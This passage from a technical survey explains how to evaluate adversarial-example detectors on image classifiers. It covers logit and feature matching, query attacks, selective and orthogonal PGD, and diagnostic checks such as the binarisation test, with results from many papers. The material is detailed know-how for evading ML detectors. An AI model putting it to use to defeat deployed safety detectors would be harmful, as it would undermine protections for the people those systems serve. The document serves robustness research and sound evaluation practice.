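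Matching the logits of a natural image keeps that lead normal, so the logit-matching attack described earlier evaded the detector easily. The version of the detector with ten sources of noise took thousands of classifier runs per image but did worse than the version with one, because it needed looser thresholds to keep the same false positive rate. Averaging over noise then completed the attack only because Tramèr and colleagues applied it to the matching loss rather than the ordinary one.

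Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had already broken the same detector independently with a similar attack. Instead of copying one image, they computed the average logits of clean images in each class, both with and without noise. Their loss is

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖₂ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′_t‖₂

where h_t and h′_t are the averages for the target class t without and with noise. They ran 50 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 8/255 and compared this with two attacks that used the Carlini-Wagner loss. These are the detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, for noise of different standard deviations on a pixel scale of −1 to 1:

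| Noise | Classifier loss only | Classifier loss, averaged over noise | Matching the class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The middle column shows how a reasonable-looking adaptive attack can make a very weak detector seem useful. At noise of 0.1, the result also depends heavily on the threshold, since the detector caught only 3.6% of the same examples at a 1% false positive rate.

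Hosseini and colleagues then tried to improve the detector by replacing the fixed test with a small neural network that takes the logits with and without noise as input. It caught at least 81.6% of the noise-averaged attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but at most 1.6% of the matching attacks. Training the network on matching examples raised that to 62.7%, but an attack that also targeted the new detector reduced it to 1.7%. After they alternated between attacking and retraining, the final detection rate was 2.9%.

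Nobody has shown that feature matching works as well against a step count. Tramèr and colleagues leave testing it against the detector of Yu and colleagues as an exercise for the reader. Matching the logits should help because it gives the image a natural margin, but K also depends on how quickly the logits change around the image, which matching them at a single point doesn't control. The attack may also fail if the classifier was adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it is hard to make such a network produce the logits of another class with a small perturbation.

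### Attacks that only use outputs

Score-based attacks use the numbers a model outputs, and decision-based attacks use only its final answers. An evaluator with full knowledge can use them on any component whose gradient is useless, although people usually associate them with attackers who cannot see inside the model. Tramèr and colleagues note that even a decision-based attack can match gradient attacks if it runs until it converges.

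A decision-based attack on a detector can work like the decision-based inner attack in A2D, starting with an image from another class and moving it towards the original. Unlike in the inner attack, the detector must accept the starting image and every later one, and the classifier must still mislabel them. The attack succeeds if the image gets within the distance limit of the original.

Yu and colleagues tested their detector on ImageNet with the boundary attack, which is an attack of this type. They counted an attack as successful if it evaded the detector with a mean squared change below 0.01. The noise test alone did not stop the attack, but adding the step counts made the attack much harder, and with all three tests it made little progress. They attributed this to the criteria being mutually exclusive.

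The line search gives a better explanation. An image within an L∞ distance of 0.1 has a mean squared change of at most 0.01, and less unless every value changes by the full 0.1. The images that Tramèr and colleagues found therefore also met the boundary attack's distance limit, but the boundary attack failed to find such images.

Randomness is likely to cause trouble for these attacks, because the detector can give different verdicts on the same image. Suppose it accepts a certain kind of image 20% of the time. An attack that tries ten such images and moves to the first one accepted has an 89% chance of continuing from an image that the detector would reject four times out of five.

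Score-based attacks have a related problem because they estimate a slope by changing the image slightly and comparing scores. If random noise makes each score vary by 0.05 and the change alters the true score by 0.001, the random error in the difference is about 70 times the signal. The attack would need to average about 5,000 pairs of runs just to make the error as small as the signal.

An evaluator who controls the code can fix the random draws during the attack, use several sets of them so that the adversarial image doesn't depend on one set, and test the result with new draws. New draws are needed because randomness can also make an attack look more successful than it is. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same image to one randomised classifier, it misclassified even clean images 5% to 10% of the time.

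Another of their cases shows that a failed query attack is weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust. ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its developers reported that it resisted a score-based and a decision-based attack, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks do poorly against randomness. A BPDA attack that ignored the randomness left the standard CIFAR-10 model with 35% accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step cut this to 15%.

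Query attacks have a clearer advantage when the output is deterministic but discontinuous. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to the image make the network's output jump. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by estimating the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations and taking 100 steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% for a model with adversarial training, and from 13.1% to 0% for one without.

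The same idea can extract a signal from a step count. K rarely changes when the image changes slightly, but its average over larger random perturbations varies smoothly. The main obstacle is the number of detector runs. With 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps, an attack needs two million runs per image, which would take about 30 days at 1.3 seconds each. A cruder estimate with fewer runs might be enough, but the binary search uses only about 14 per line.

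Some evaluations craft examples on a substitute model without querying the detector during the attack, and rely on the examples transferring. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they are a weak test of a defence that claims to stop only half of all attacks. Query attacks on detectors have received less study. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which selected the detector from *The Odds are Odd* for testing, reported no known earlier work on whether an attacker could evade that detector through queries alone.

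### Choosing between them

The line search is the natural first choice for a detector that accepts only a middle range of depths, if ordinary PGD can fool the classifier. If the detector rejects only low step counts, there may be no upper limit on depth, so the evaluator should test x′ itself before searching the line.

Feature matching suits detectors that use the classifier's logits or internal activations, especially when they combine many measurements. The evaluator doesn't have to work out a safe range for each measurement, because the natural image provides target values for all of them. Trying several natural images from each wrong class helps, since some will be much easier to match than others.

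Query attacks are most useful when the classifier's gradients are unreliable, or as a check on a gradient attack that has failed. If a line search with a looser distance limit finds an image that fools the classifier and passes the detector, a decision-based query attack can start from that image and try to bring it within the real limit.

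## Gradient attacks that handle the classifier and the detector in turn

If a detector has a usable gradient, or the attacker has built a surrogate loss for it, the usual attack minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

Here L is the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong class t, so it falls as the classifier favours t more. The second term is the detector's score or a surrogate for it, and λ sets its weight. The attacker has to find a good λ, and Gursoy and Mansard's results showed how much of a detector's weakness a bad choice can hide.

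### Why a single weight may not work

Bryniarski and colleagues give two reasons why tuning the weight λ may not be enough. First, only a certain range of weights produces a successful adversarial image, and the attacker doesn't know this range in advance. Second, the weight has to suit both the start and the end of the attack, because neural network losses aren't convex and a bad start can lead the attack to a poor solution. In the worst case, no constant weight suits both stages.

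Cross-entropy can cause this problem because its gradient shrinks almost to zero as the classifier becomes confident in t. If the weight on the detector's term is small enough for the classifier's loss to dominate at first, the detector's term may still dominate later and pull the image back towards its original class. If the weight is much larger, the image may never leave that class.

Bryniarski and colleagues call the typical result perturbation waste, where an image satisfies one condition by a wide margin while failing the other. For example, the detector's score may be far below its threshold while the classifier still classifies the image correctly. The attacker has used part of a limited perturbation budget on a condition the image already met.

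### Selective and orthogonal PGD

Selective PGD needs no weight because each step uses only one loss. If the classifier does not yet output t, the step follows the gradient of L. Otherwise, it follows the gradient of g. If a step against the detector restores the original label, the next step follows the gradient of L again.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so these steps can undo each other. Orthogonal PGD reduces the problem by removing from each gradient its component along the other. Writing a for the gradient of L and b for the gradient of g, the direction v is

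v = a − [(a · b) / (b · b)] b, if the classifier does not yet output t

v = b − [(a · b) / (a · a)] a, if it does

and the next image is Π(x′ − αv). In the first case v is at right angles to b, so a short step lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. The second case does the reverse.

The formula that Bryniarski and colleagues print is easy to misread. For the first case, they subtract proj_{∇L} ∇g from ∇L. In the usual notation, this term is the component of ∇g along ∇L, so subtracting it would only rescale or reverse ∇L and would not make it orthogonal to ∇g. They say in the text that the result should be orthogonal to ∇g, as it is in the version above.

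### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an attacker can change two pixel values by u₁ and u₂, each between −3 and 3. The classifier errs when C = 2 − u₁ is zero or less, and the detector accepts the image when D = 4u₁ − 3u₂ − 1 is zero or less. At the clean image, (0, 0), C is 2 and D is −1, so the classifier is right and the detector accepts. Raising u₁ to 2 fools the classifier but also raises D. The attacker can fool the classifier and still have the image accepted at points such as (2, 2.5), where C is 0 and D is −0.5.

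Signed PGD on C + λD never meets both conditions with a fixed weight. The gradient of C + λD is (−1 + 4λ, −3λ). For weights between 0 and 0.25, u₁ and u₂ rise together until they reach (3, 3), and no point on the way meets both conditions. For weights above 0.25, u₁ falls, and at exactly 0.25 it doesn't move. Changing the weight during the attack can meet both conditions. With a step size of 0.5, four steps at λ = 0.1 and a fifth at λ = 0.25 end at (2, 2.5), which does so.

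| Attack, in signed steps of 0.5 | Steps | End point | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.1 | 6 | (3, 3) | −1 | 2 | Detector rejects |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 6 | (−3, 3) | 5 | −22 | Classifier is right |
| Selective PGD | 14 | (2, 2.5) | 0 | −0.5 | Success |
| Orthogonal PGD | 5 | (2, 2.5) | 0 | −0.5 | Success |

Selective PGD uses the gradients (−1, 0) for C and (4, −3) for D. It first raises u₁ to 2 in four steps. Each detector step then raises u₂ by 0.5 but also lowers u₁ by 0.5, so the classifier is correct again and the next step has to restore u₁.

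For orthogonal PGD, a · b is −4 and b · b is 25, so the first direction is (−1, 0) + (4/25)(4, −3) = (−0.36, −0.48), which is orthogonal to (4, −3). Four signed steps lead to (2, 2), where the classifier errs. The second direction is (4, −3) + 4(−1, 0) = (0, −3), so the fifth step raises only u₂ and the attack succeeds.

The example also shows that taking signs spoils the orthogonality. An unsigned step along the first direction would have left D at −1, but the four signed steps raised it to 1. Selective PGD still did much worse, raising D to 7 by the time the classifier erred. Clipping at the distance limit can also spoil the orthogonality.

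### Tests on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- **Honeypot.** The developers train the classifier to respond to planted patterns, which attacks then tend to find. The detector rejects an image if its internal activations resemble those that a planted pattern causes.
- **Dense Layer Analysis (DLA).** A second network looks for adversarial patterns in the activations of the classifier's dense layers.
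- **Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID).** A second classifier works on a wavelet transform of the image, and the detector compares its output with that of the first.
- **SPAM.** This detector borrows a method for finding hidden messages in images. It measures how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another.

The SPAM tests used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10. Each attack aimed for a random wrong class. The next table gives joint success at detector false positive rates of 5% and 50%, alongside the highest success rate from the original evaluations. The limits are L∞ distances, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

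| Detector | Limit | Original claim | Selective, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 5% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 0.01 | 2% | 99.8% | 50.5% | 100% | 93% |
| | 0.031 | – | 99.6% | 62.8% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | 0.01 | At most 13% | 83% | 44.1% | 37.4% | 16.3% |
| | 0.031 | – | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 71.8% |
| SID | 0.01 | At most 9% | 91.1% | 49.1% | 93.1% | 76.6% |
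| | 0.031 | – | 100% | 88.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM | 0.01 | 3% | – | – | 98.8% | 54% |
| | 0.031 | 3% | – | – | 100% | 62% |

Even at a 50% false positive rate, which is far too high for practical use, the better attack on each detector succeeded at least 62% of the time at the larger limit. The Honeypot and DLA developers confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detectors, so mistakes in converting the code can't explain those two results.

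Neither attack is always better. On DLA at the smaller limit, selective PGD succeeded more than twice as often as orthogonal PGD, while orthogonal PGD did better on Honeypot and SID at the 50% false positive rate. An evaluator should run both and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

The SPAM result is weaker evidence about the original detector. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector and replaced its final stage, an ensemble that is hard to differentiate, with a small neural network. The features are also discrete, because they count how often rounded pixel differences occur together. The attack used a smooth version in which each count varies with the unrounded differences. The printed formula divides by the rounded difference, so a reimplementation has to handle rounded differences of zero separately. The result shows that SPAM features don't reliably expose adversarial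 examples, but it doesn't directly measure the published detector's detection rate.

The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from handling the losses in turn, because it compares the new attacks with the developers' own evaluations, which may have been weak for other reasons. A carefully tuned weighted sum of the losses might have broken some of these detectors too.

### Applying the updates to a step count

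A raw step count gives these methods a gradient of zero. Once the classifier outputs t, selective PGD switches to the detector's gradient and so stops moving the image. This leaves the image just past the decision boundary, and A2D is designed on the assumption that adversarial examples lie there. Using a weighted sum would work better, because it would keep pushing the image further past the boundary. Orthogonal PGD stops in the same place as selective PGD. Before that, it divides by b · b, which is zero, so the code needs a safeguard.

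The attacker needs a surrogate for the step count, such as the logit margin. Selective PGD works well with a margin penalty. After the image crosses the decision boundary, the penalty pushes it farther past it until its margin is in the range the detector accepts.

Orthogonal PGD is poorly suited to the same penalty. The classifier's loss and the margin depend on the image in almost the same way, so their gradients are nearly parallel, and removing the component of one along the other leaves almost nothing. In the linear example with two classes, it leaves exactly zero. If the code then takes signs, rounding errors may determine the direction in which the image moves. Against A2D, the losses don't conflict, because both fall as the margin grows, so the projection is unnecessary. A simple precaution is to project only when a · b is negative, that is, when lowering one loss would raise the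 other. If the gradients are almost exactly opposite, selective PGD or the line search is a better choice.

### Joint attacks in recent evaluations

Recent papers on detectors usually include some joint attack, but the strength of these attacks varies widely. One evaluation found a plain weighted sum stronger than orthogonal PGD. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that uses small networks to reconstruct the classifier's earlier activations from its last layer. It checks for large reconstruction errors concentrated in a few layers and for predictions that change too easily under learned image transformations.

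In the revised version of the paper, Yun and colleagues attacked the detector on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. Among images that the classifier originally got right, orthogonal PGD fooled both the classifier and the detector on 66%. A weighted sum, with BPDA for the non-smooth parts, did so on 77% to 79% across three weights. Orthogonal PGD did worse even though the conditions seemed to favour it, because the gradients for fooling the classifier and for lowering the reconstruction score conflicted strongly, with a median cosine of −0.76 on 1,000 adversarial examples. The attacks may have differed in other settings, but an evaluator can't assume that the newer method makes the weighted sum unnecessary.

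These attacks are strong enough to show that the detector alone is not robust, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks put it under substantial stress. Their result for the detector combined with an adversarially trained classifier needs more support. The weighted sum succeeded against that combination on only 6% to 7% of images. With λ = 1, joint success was 6.7% at a 5% false positive rate and 6.6% at 20%, so nearly all the successful images were well below the detector's threshold. This could indicate perturbation waste, in which the attack lowers the detector's score further than necessary and leaves too little of the budget for the classifier. Reporting separate failure rates for the classifier and the detector would help settle this, as would running selective PGD and testing more weights.

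To check for gradient masking, Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, an attack that doesn't use gradients. It succeeded on only 2.4% of images with the detector in place. But SimBA queried only the classifier, so it was an oblivious attack and can't show whether the detector's gradients misled the other attacks. Their comparison with older detectors has a similar weakness. It lists DLA as 62.6% robust at a limit of 0.01, which matches the orthogonal result in the table above, although Selective PGD had already reduced that to 17%.

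### A fixed weight, and a batch of images

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for models such as CLIP, which represent images and text as points in a shared space. One version measures an image's average distance to its nearest clean neighbours. Another estimates its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The joint attack subtracted 0.1 times the detector's score from the main loss, and the paper reports no other weight.

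In tests on matching images with text, even this attack cut the AUC of the nearest-neighbour version from 96–100% to 51–74% under two of the three attack types. The LID version held up better on most models, but in one test on CLIP its AUC fell from 99% to 32%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the detector as robust, but the results support this only for the LID version, and only on some models.

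Some of the high LID figures may also reflect a weak attack. On the ALBEF model, the detector's AUC was 74% against one type of attack that ignored the detector and 90% against a version that took it into account. Knowing about the detector should never make an attack worse, because the attacker can always set the weight on the detector term to zero. The two tests used different numbers of reference images, which may explain part of the difference. The attack also optimised against a different set of clean reference images from the one the detector used, and averaging the score over many such sets might make it transfer better. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues say the detector also withstood selective PGD, but they describe the results above in similar terms, so the claim can only be judged from the numbers.

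Some detectors judge a whole batch of images at once. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining a measure of how widely the images' features spread with a measure of how they vary under random noise. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the test detected every ten-image batch from ordinary PGD and 82% of those from a joint attack, rising to 99.8% with batches of 20. When the joint attack targeted the spread statistic alone, that statistic detected only 19% of ten-image batches.

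Zhou and colleagues conclude that the test is robust because larger batches restore its power. But an attacker can also dilute a batch by mixing adversarial images with clean ones. In a batch of 50 that was 80% clean, the test caught ordinary PGD only 35% of the time, even though PGD does not try to evade it. In their main experiments, they evaluated dilution and the joint attack separately, but showing robustness to an informed attacker requires evaluating them together.

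### Detectors trained on joint attacks

Some developers now use joint attacks to train the detector as well as to test it. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained six detectors on each of three datasets to recognise ordinary PGD examples, and the detectors caught almost all of them. With the detectors set to a 5% false positive rate, orthogonal PGD at a limit of 16/255 then fooled both the classifier and the detector an average of 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two datasets. After further training on orthogonal PGD examples, no detector let through more than 5% of orthogonal attacks or 6% of selective ones.

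The low success rates are probably partly due to the attack. Lapid and colleagues found that success generally fell as they raised the perturbation limit. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so a properly working attack should do at least as well. Their step size of 0.03 was also almost half the limit of 0.063, which may have been too coarse once training had changed the detector. The attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps, which Lapid and colleagues took as a sign of robustness, but the same thing happens when an optimiser gets stuck. By Tramèr's argument, detection this robust at 16/255 would imply a classifier with over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any change of up to 8/255. A claim that strong needs testing with attacks that use smaller steps, several restarts and losses not used to train the detector.

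The evaluation by Vashagh and Razavi-Far supports the more modest claim that adaptive training helps against PGD. They train their second network, the verifier, on images that both fool the classifier and challenge the verifier. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing this training cut the AUC under PGD from 81.66% to 0.98% and raised the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepted from 53.80% to 99.80%. The comparison is good evidence because the attack was clearly strong enough to defeat the detector without adaptive training. But the full detector still accepted more than half of these examples, so it is far from secure.

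During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also push the internal activations of adversarial images toward those of clean ones, which seems to have made detection worse. Without this step, the average acceptance rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 57% to 51%, but the verifier's accuracy on clean images also fell.

They tested the detector with two more L∞ attacks. One was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and the other started from examples made by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and refined them against the detector. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks gave acceptance rates within half a percentage point of each other, which makes it less likely that a badly tuned optimiser affected the result. But all three finished by following gradients that took the detector into account, so they could share a weakness in the loss. The 57% is therefore best read as a lower bound on what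 an informed attacker can achieve.

In *GraphRectify* (2026), the same two researchers used four joint attacks and gave every detector the same images and random starting points. This makes the comparison fairer, because no detector can look better just by getting easier images or starting points. But it doesn't make the attacks stronger, so all the detectors could still look more robust than they are.

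The verifier did much worse under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 partly because that attack had a looser limit. Changing every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74, while the L2 attack was allowed up to 3.0. On STL-10, whose images are normally 96 × 96, the same change gives a distance of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight. There the verifier accepted only 38% of the L2 examples, compared with 51% of the PGD examples.

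## Checking whether the attack or the detector failed

When an attack fails, the evaluator can try it on easier versions of the same problem, where a working attack has to succeed. Most of the basic checks below come from Carlini and colleagues. They warn that a useless defence could probably pass everything on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences don't meet every item.

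### Basic checks, in order

The evaluator should start by attacking the classifier with the detector set to accept everything. PGD at an L∞ limit of 8/255 should bring an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy close to zero. If the classifier was adversarially trained, its accuracy should fall to about the level the best published attacks reach. A clearly higher accuracy means the attack is failing even without the detector.

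This check should use the full evaluation code, because the fault may lie outside the attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence with a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack. The evaluation code had not frozen the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages over the data, so the network behaved differently during the attack. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 cut the accuracy to 1% or less. In another evaluation, the attack pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it corrected some of the classifier's existing mistakes.

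Next, the evaluator attacks the classifier together with one detector criterion at a time, leaving that criterion's threshold unchanged. Against the detector of Yu and colleagues, an image deep inside the wrong class should pass the noise test, and an image just past the boundary should pass the step-count test. If the attack can't pass a criterion alone, the surrogate for that criterion is the first thing to suspect. If it passes each one alone but never both together, the criteria may conflict, or the attack may be combining them badly. Yu and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this second pattern, and the line search later showed that the attack had combined the criteria badly.

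Loosening the detector's threshold gives a more gradual version of the same check. When the threshold is so loose that the detector accepts everything, joint success should equal the success rate on the classifier alone, and it should fall as the threshold tightens. If joint success drops to near zero while the detector still accepts 99% of clean images, the attack is producing images unlike almost any clean one, which is typical of an attack that ignores the detector.

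Raising the perturbation limit should never lower joint success, and with no limit the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a clean one from another class that the detector accepts. Carlini and colleagues point out that a classifier without a detector can't do better than guessing at an L∞ limit of 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image plain grey. That argument doesn't apply to a detector, which may reject the grey image. The evaluator may therefore have to raise the limit to 1.0, where the attacker can reach every possible image. An attack that still fails at that limit is certainly broken.

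The attack also needs enough steps. Doubling the number of steps or adding random starting points should leave the success rate about the same. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starting points. They expect attacks at a limit of 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but cite one case that needed a million.

With a step-counting detector, more attack steps can also turn a success back into a failure, because the image may move past the range of depths that the detector accepts. The evaluator should therefore run the real detector on intermediate images and keep any that succeed. Standard code may not do this. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returns the last image even if only an earlier one was adversarial.

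Different losses should give similar results. Pintor and colleagues re-tested several defences with APGD, using both cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as losses. DLR divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. They then corrected the faults they found in the original attacks. The table gives the accuracy of four of these defences on 100 images each.

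| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test from Yu and colleagues' detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |

The first defence would have looked fairly strong if tested only with DLR, and distillation would have looked nearly perfect if tested only with cross-entropy. Neither loss is reliably better, so a large gap between their results is a reason to investigate, not just to report the lower figure.

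The 1% in the first row seems to come from the noise test and doesn't measure the step count. Pintor and colleagues describe the test they used as measuring how much the classifier's decision changes around an image. Their corrected attack takes signed steps, which probably push images deep into the wrong class. Noise rarely changes the classifier's answer there, but a step-count test might still reject the images.

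Finally, the evaluator compares the adaptive attack with an oblivious one, image by image. The adaptive attack should break nearly every image that the oblivious attack breaks. If it misses many of them, the detector's loss term probably has too much weight or a gradient that points the wrong way. If the two attacks produce identical images from the same starting points, the detector's term has no gradient.

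### Comparing with a search that uses no gradients

Attacks that don't use gradients should usually do worse than those that do. If one succeeds on images where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack has a weakness. The simplest gradient-free attack is random search. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. At 1.3 seconds per run, 100,000 runs of Yu and colleagues' detector would take 36 hours per image. Running the classifier first, and the detector only on misclassified samples, would save most of that time.

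Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues propose a more systematic search in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They take a slice of image space with one to six dimensions, test a grid of images across it, and run PGD within the same slice. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found an adversarial example for every image that any method could break. On a network with the k-Winners-Take-All defence, a single PGD run succeeded on 63% of the breakable images, 20 runs on 91%, and the grid on 95%.

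This search suits step counters because it uses only the detector's decision. At the same speed, searching a two-dimensional grid of 51 × 51 images would take up to 56 minutes for each original image. A slice in an arbitrary direction may contain no adversarial examples, so it makes sense to use the direction that PGD finds as one of the two dimensions, which makes the line search a one-dimensional version of the grid search.

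### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned six common faults into automatic warnings. The thresholds below are the ones they used.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code can't compute it | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by an average of 10% or more | Average the loss over random changes |
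| Silent success | The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total fall in the loss came in the last ten steps | Change the step size or add steps |
| Transfer failure | The image beats the surrogate but not the real defence | Choose a better surrogate or loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation limit | Change the loss |

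The first two indicators are checked on a small sample before the attack is run, because either fault would make the full run pointless. The next three are checked after the attack has finished, and the last is for an attack that still fails when no other indicator has triggered.

The original attack on Yu and colleagues' test triggered the indicators for incomplete optimisation and unconstrained failure. It took 50 steps using the raw gradient, which was often too small to move the image far. The corrected attack in the table took 100 steps using only the gradient's sign.

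Two of the indicators can miss the main problem with a step count K, which is that it usually stays constant between neighbouring images and so provides no gradient. If the evaluator adds λK to the classifier's loss, the total still has a gradient, so the first indicator doesn't trigger even though λK contributes nothing to that gradient. Checking each term separately would reveal this. The second indicator looks for a loss that varies too much between neighbouring images, so it would trigger mainly when the detector's own randomness, such as a random target class, changes K.

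The most useful indicator is probably transfer failure, where images satisfy the attack's surrogate for the detector but the detector rejects them. Suppose the surrogate is a range of logit margins that the evaluator believes the detector accepts. If the attack brings the margin into that range on nearly every image but the detector rejects 40% of them, the surrogate is wrong and more steps won't help.

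An attack that triggers no indicator may still be weak, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. A triggered indicator also doesn't prove that a robustness figure is wrong. The indicator for unconstrained failure triggered on all six published robust classifiers they tested, in most cases on two to five of the ten images checked. They judged those evaluations unreliable but didn't show that a better attack within the original limit would lower the accuracies.

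### The binarisation test

A more direct check is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack can find one. Zimmermann and colleagues do this by replacing the classifier's last layer with one that separates only two classes. For each clean image x and perturbation limit ε, the test has five steps:

1. **Draw two sets of images.** The inner set contains x and random images somewhat closer to it than ε. The boundary set contains one or more random images at a distance of exactly ε.
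2. **Extract features.** Run both sets through every layer of the network except the last.
3. **Train a new last layer.** It must label every inner image 0 and every boundary image 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this x.
4. **Rescale the logits.** Match their range to that of the original network, since some attacks fail on very large or very small logits.
5. **Run the attack on the new network.** The settings stay the same as in the original evaluation.

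The new network labels x as 0 and the boundary images as 1, so each boundary image is an adversarial example within the limit. If the attack finds none, the problem is in the attack. The test score is the share of clean images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%.

A high score is weak evidence that the attack works well if the planted example is easy to find, so the paper also runs a random attack. This draws roughly as many random images within the limit as the real attack makes queries, and the real attack should do much better. Adding inner images or placing the new decision boundary closer to the planted example makes the test harder, and adding boundary images makes it easier. The paper recommends starting with the hardest version and easing it until the real attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing that result with the random attack's.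 If the real attack doesn't get a near-perfect score on any version, it fails the test.

A defence with a detector needs two tests. In the regular test, the evaluator redraws the boundary images until the detector accepts them, so the planted example is one that the new network labels 1 and the detector accepts. But if the detector accepts almost everything near x, an attack that ignores it could pass this test. The inverted test therefore reverses the detector's verdict, so the attack must find an image that the new network labels 1 and the real detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

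Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of which were detectors. Eleven of the evaluations failed. One of these had used only an oblivious attack against its detector, and that attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that matched the features of a natural image scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

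The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One attacked the predicted label, a mistake the test can't catch because the new network classifies x correctly by construction, so the predicted and true labels are the same. In the other, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and attempts to make the test harder failed. Strong attacks can also fail the test. Four of the improved attacks on the eleven defences whose original evaluations failed still scored below 95%, although they had broken or badly weakened those defences. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but not to doubt adversarial examples the attack has found.

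### Applying the test to a step counter

None of the three detectors counts steps. The test is harder to apply to a detector that does, because such a detector runs its own attack on the classifier, and the test replaces the classifier's last layer. The evaluator has to choose which network this inner attack should use.

Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector unchanged, which would mean running the inner attack on the original network. The label and the step count then come from different networks. This removes the usual conflict, in which pushing an image deeper into the wrong class also raises its count. Random noise of size ε rarely changes an ordinary network's answer, so the detector will probably accept most boundary images, and an oblivious attack could pass the regular test. The inverted test is more informative because the attack has to push the count out of the accepted range,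 and a term with no gradient doesn't help it do that.

If the inner attack uses the new network instead, the conflict returns, but the detector may reject the planted example. The hard version of the test puts the decision boundary very close to that example, so the inner attack would probably need only a step or two to change its class. A2D would reject the example because it took so few steps, and Yu and colleagues' detector would probably reject it because noise would push it back across the boundary. The evaluator would have to move the boundary away from the planted example, set new thresholds for the new network and confirm that the detector accepts the example.

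If someone has already broken a detector, a simpler control is to test the new attack on the same inputs, with the same thresholds and limit. The line search beat Yu and colleagues' detector on more than 99% of ImageNet inputs, so a new gradient attack should break most of them too. The four-term attack would have failed this check, since the detector caught at least 49% of its examples.

### Comparing the claim with robust classifiers

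Tramèr's proof that a robust detector implies a robust classifier at half the distance provides a check that needs no attack. The defence counts as robust on an image if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean version, and rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. The share of images on which this holds is at least

1 − false positive rate − false negative rate − clean error rate

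The false negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector accepts. For example, a detector with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, combined with a classifier that gets 6% of clean images wrong, would be robust on at least 79% of images. If the claim covers changes of up to 16/255, it implies that there is a classifier that is at least 79% accurate under any change of up to 8/255.

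The evaluator can compare this with the accuracy that real classifiers keep under strong attacks:

| Claim for a detector | Equivalent limit for a classifier | Known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 8/255 | 70.69% for one leading model |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4/255 | About 79% in 2021, without extra training data |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 4/255 | 26% to 64% |

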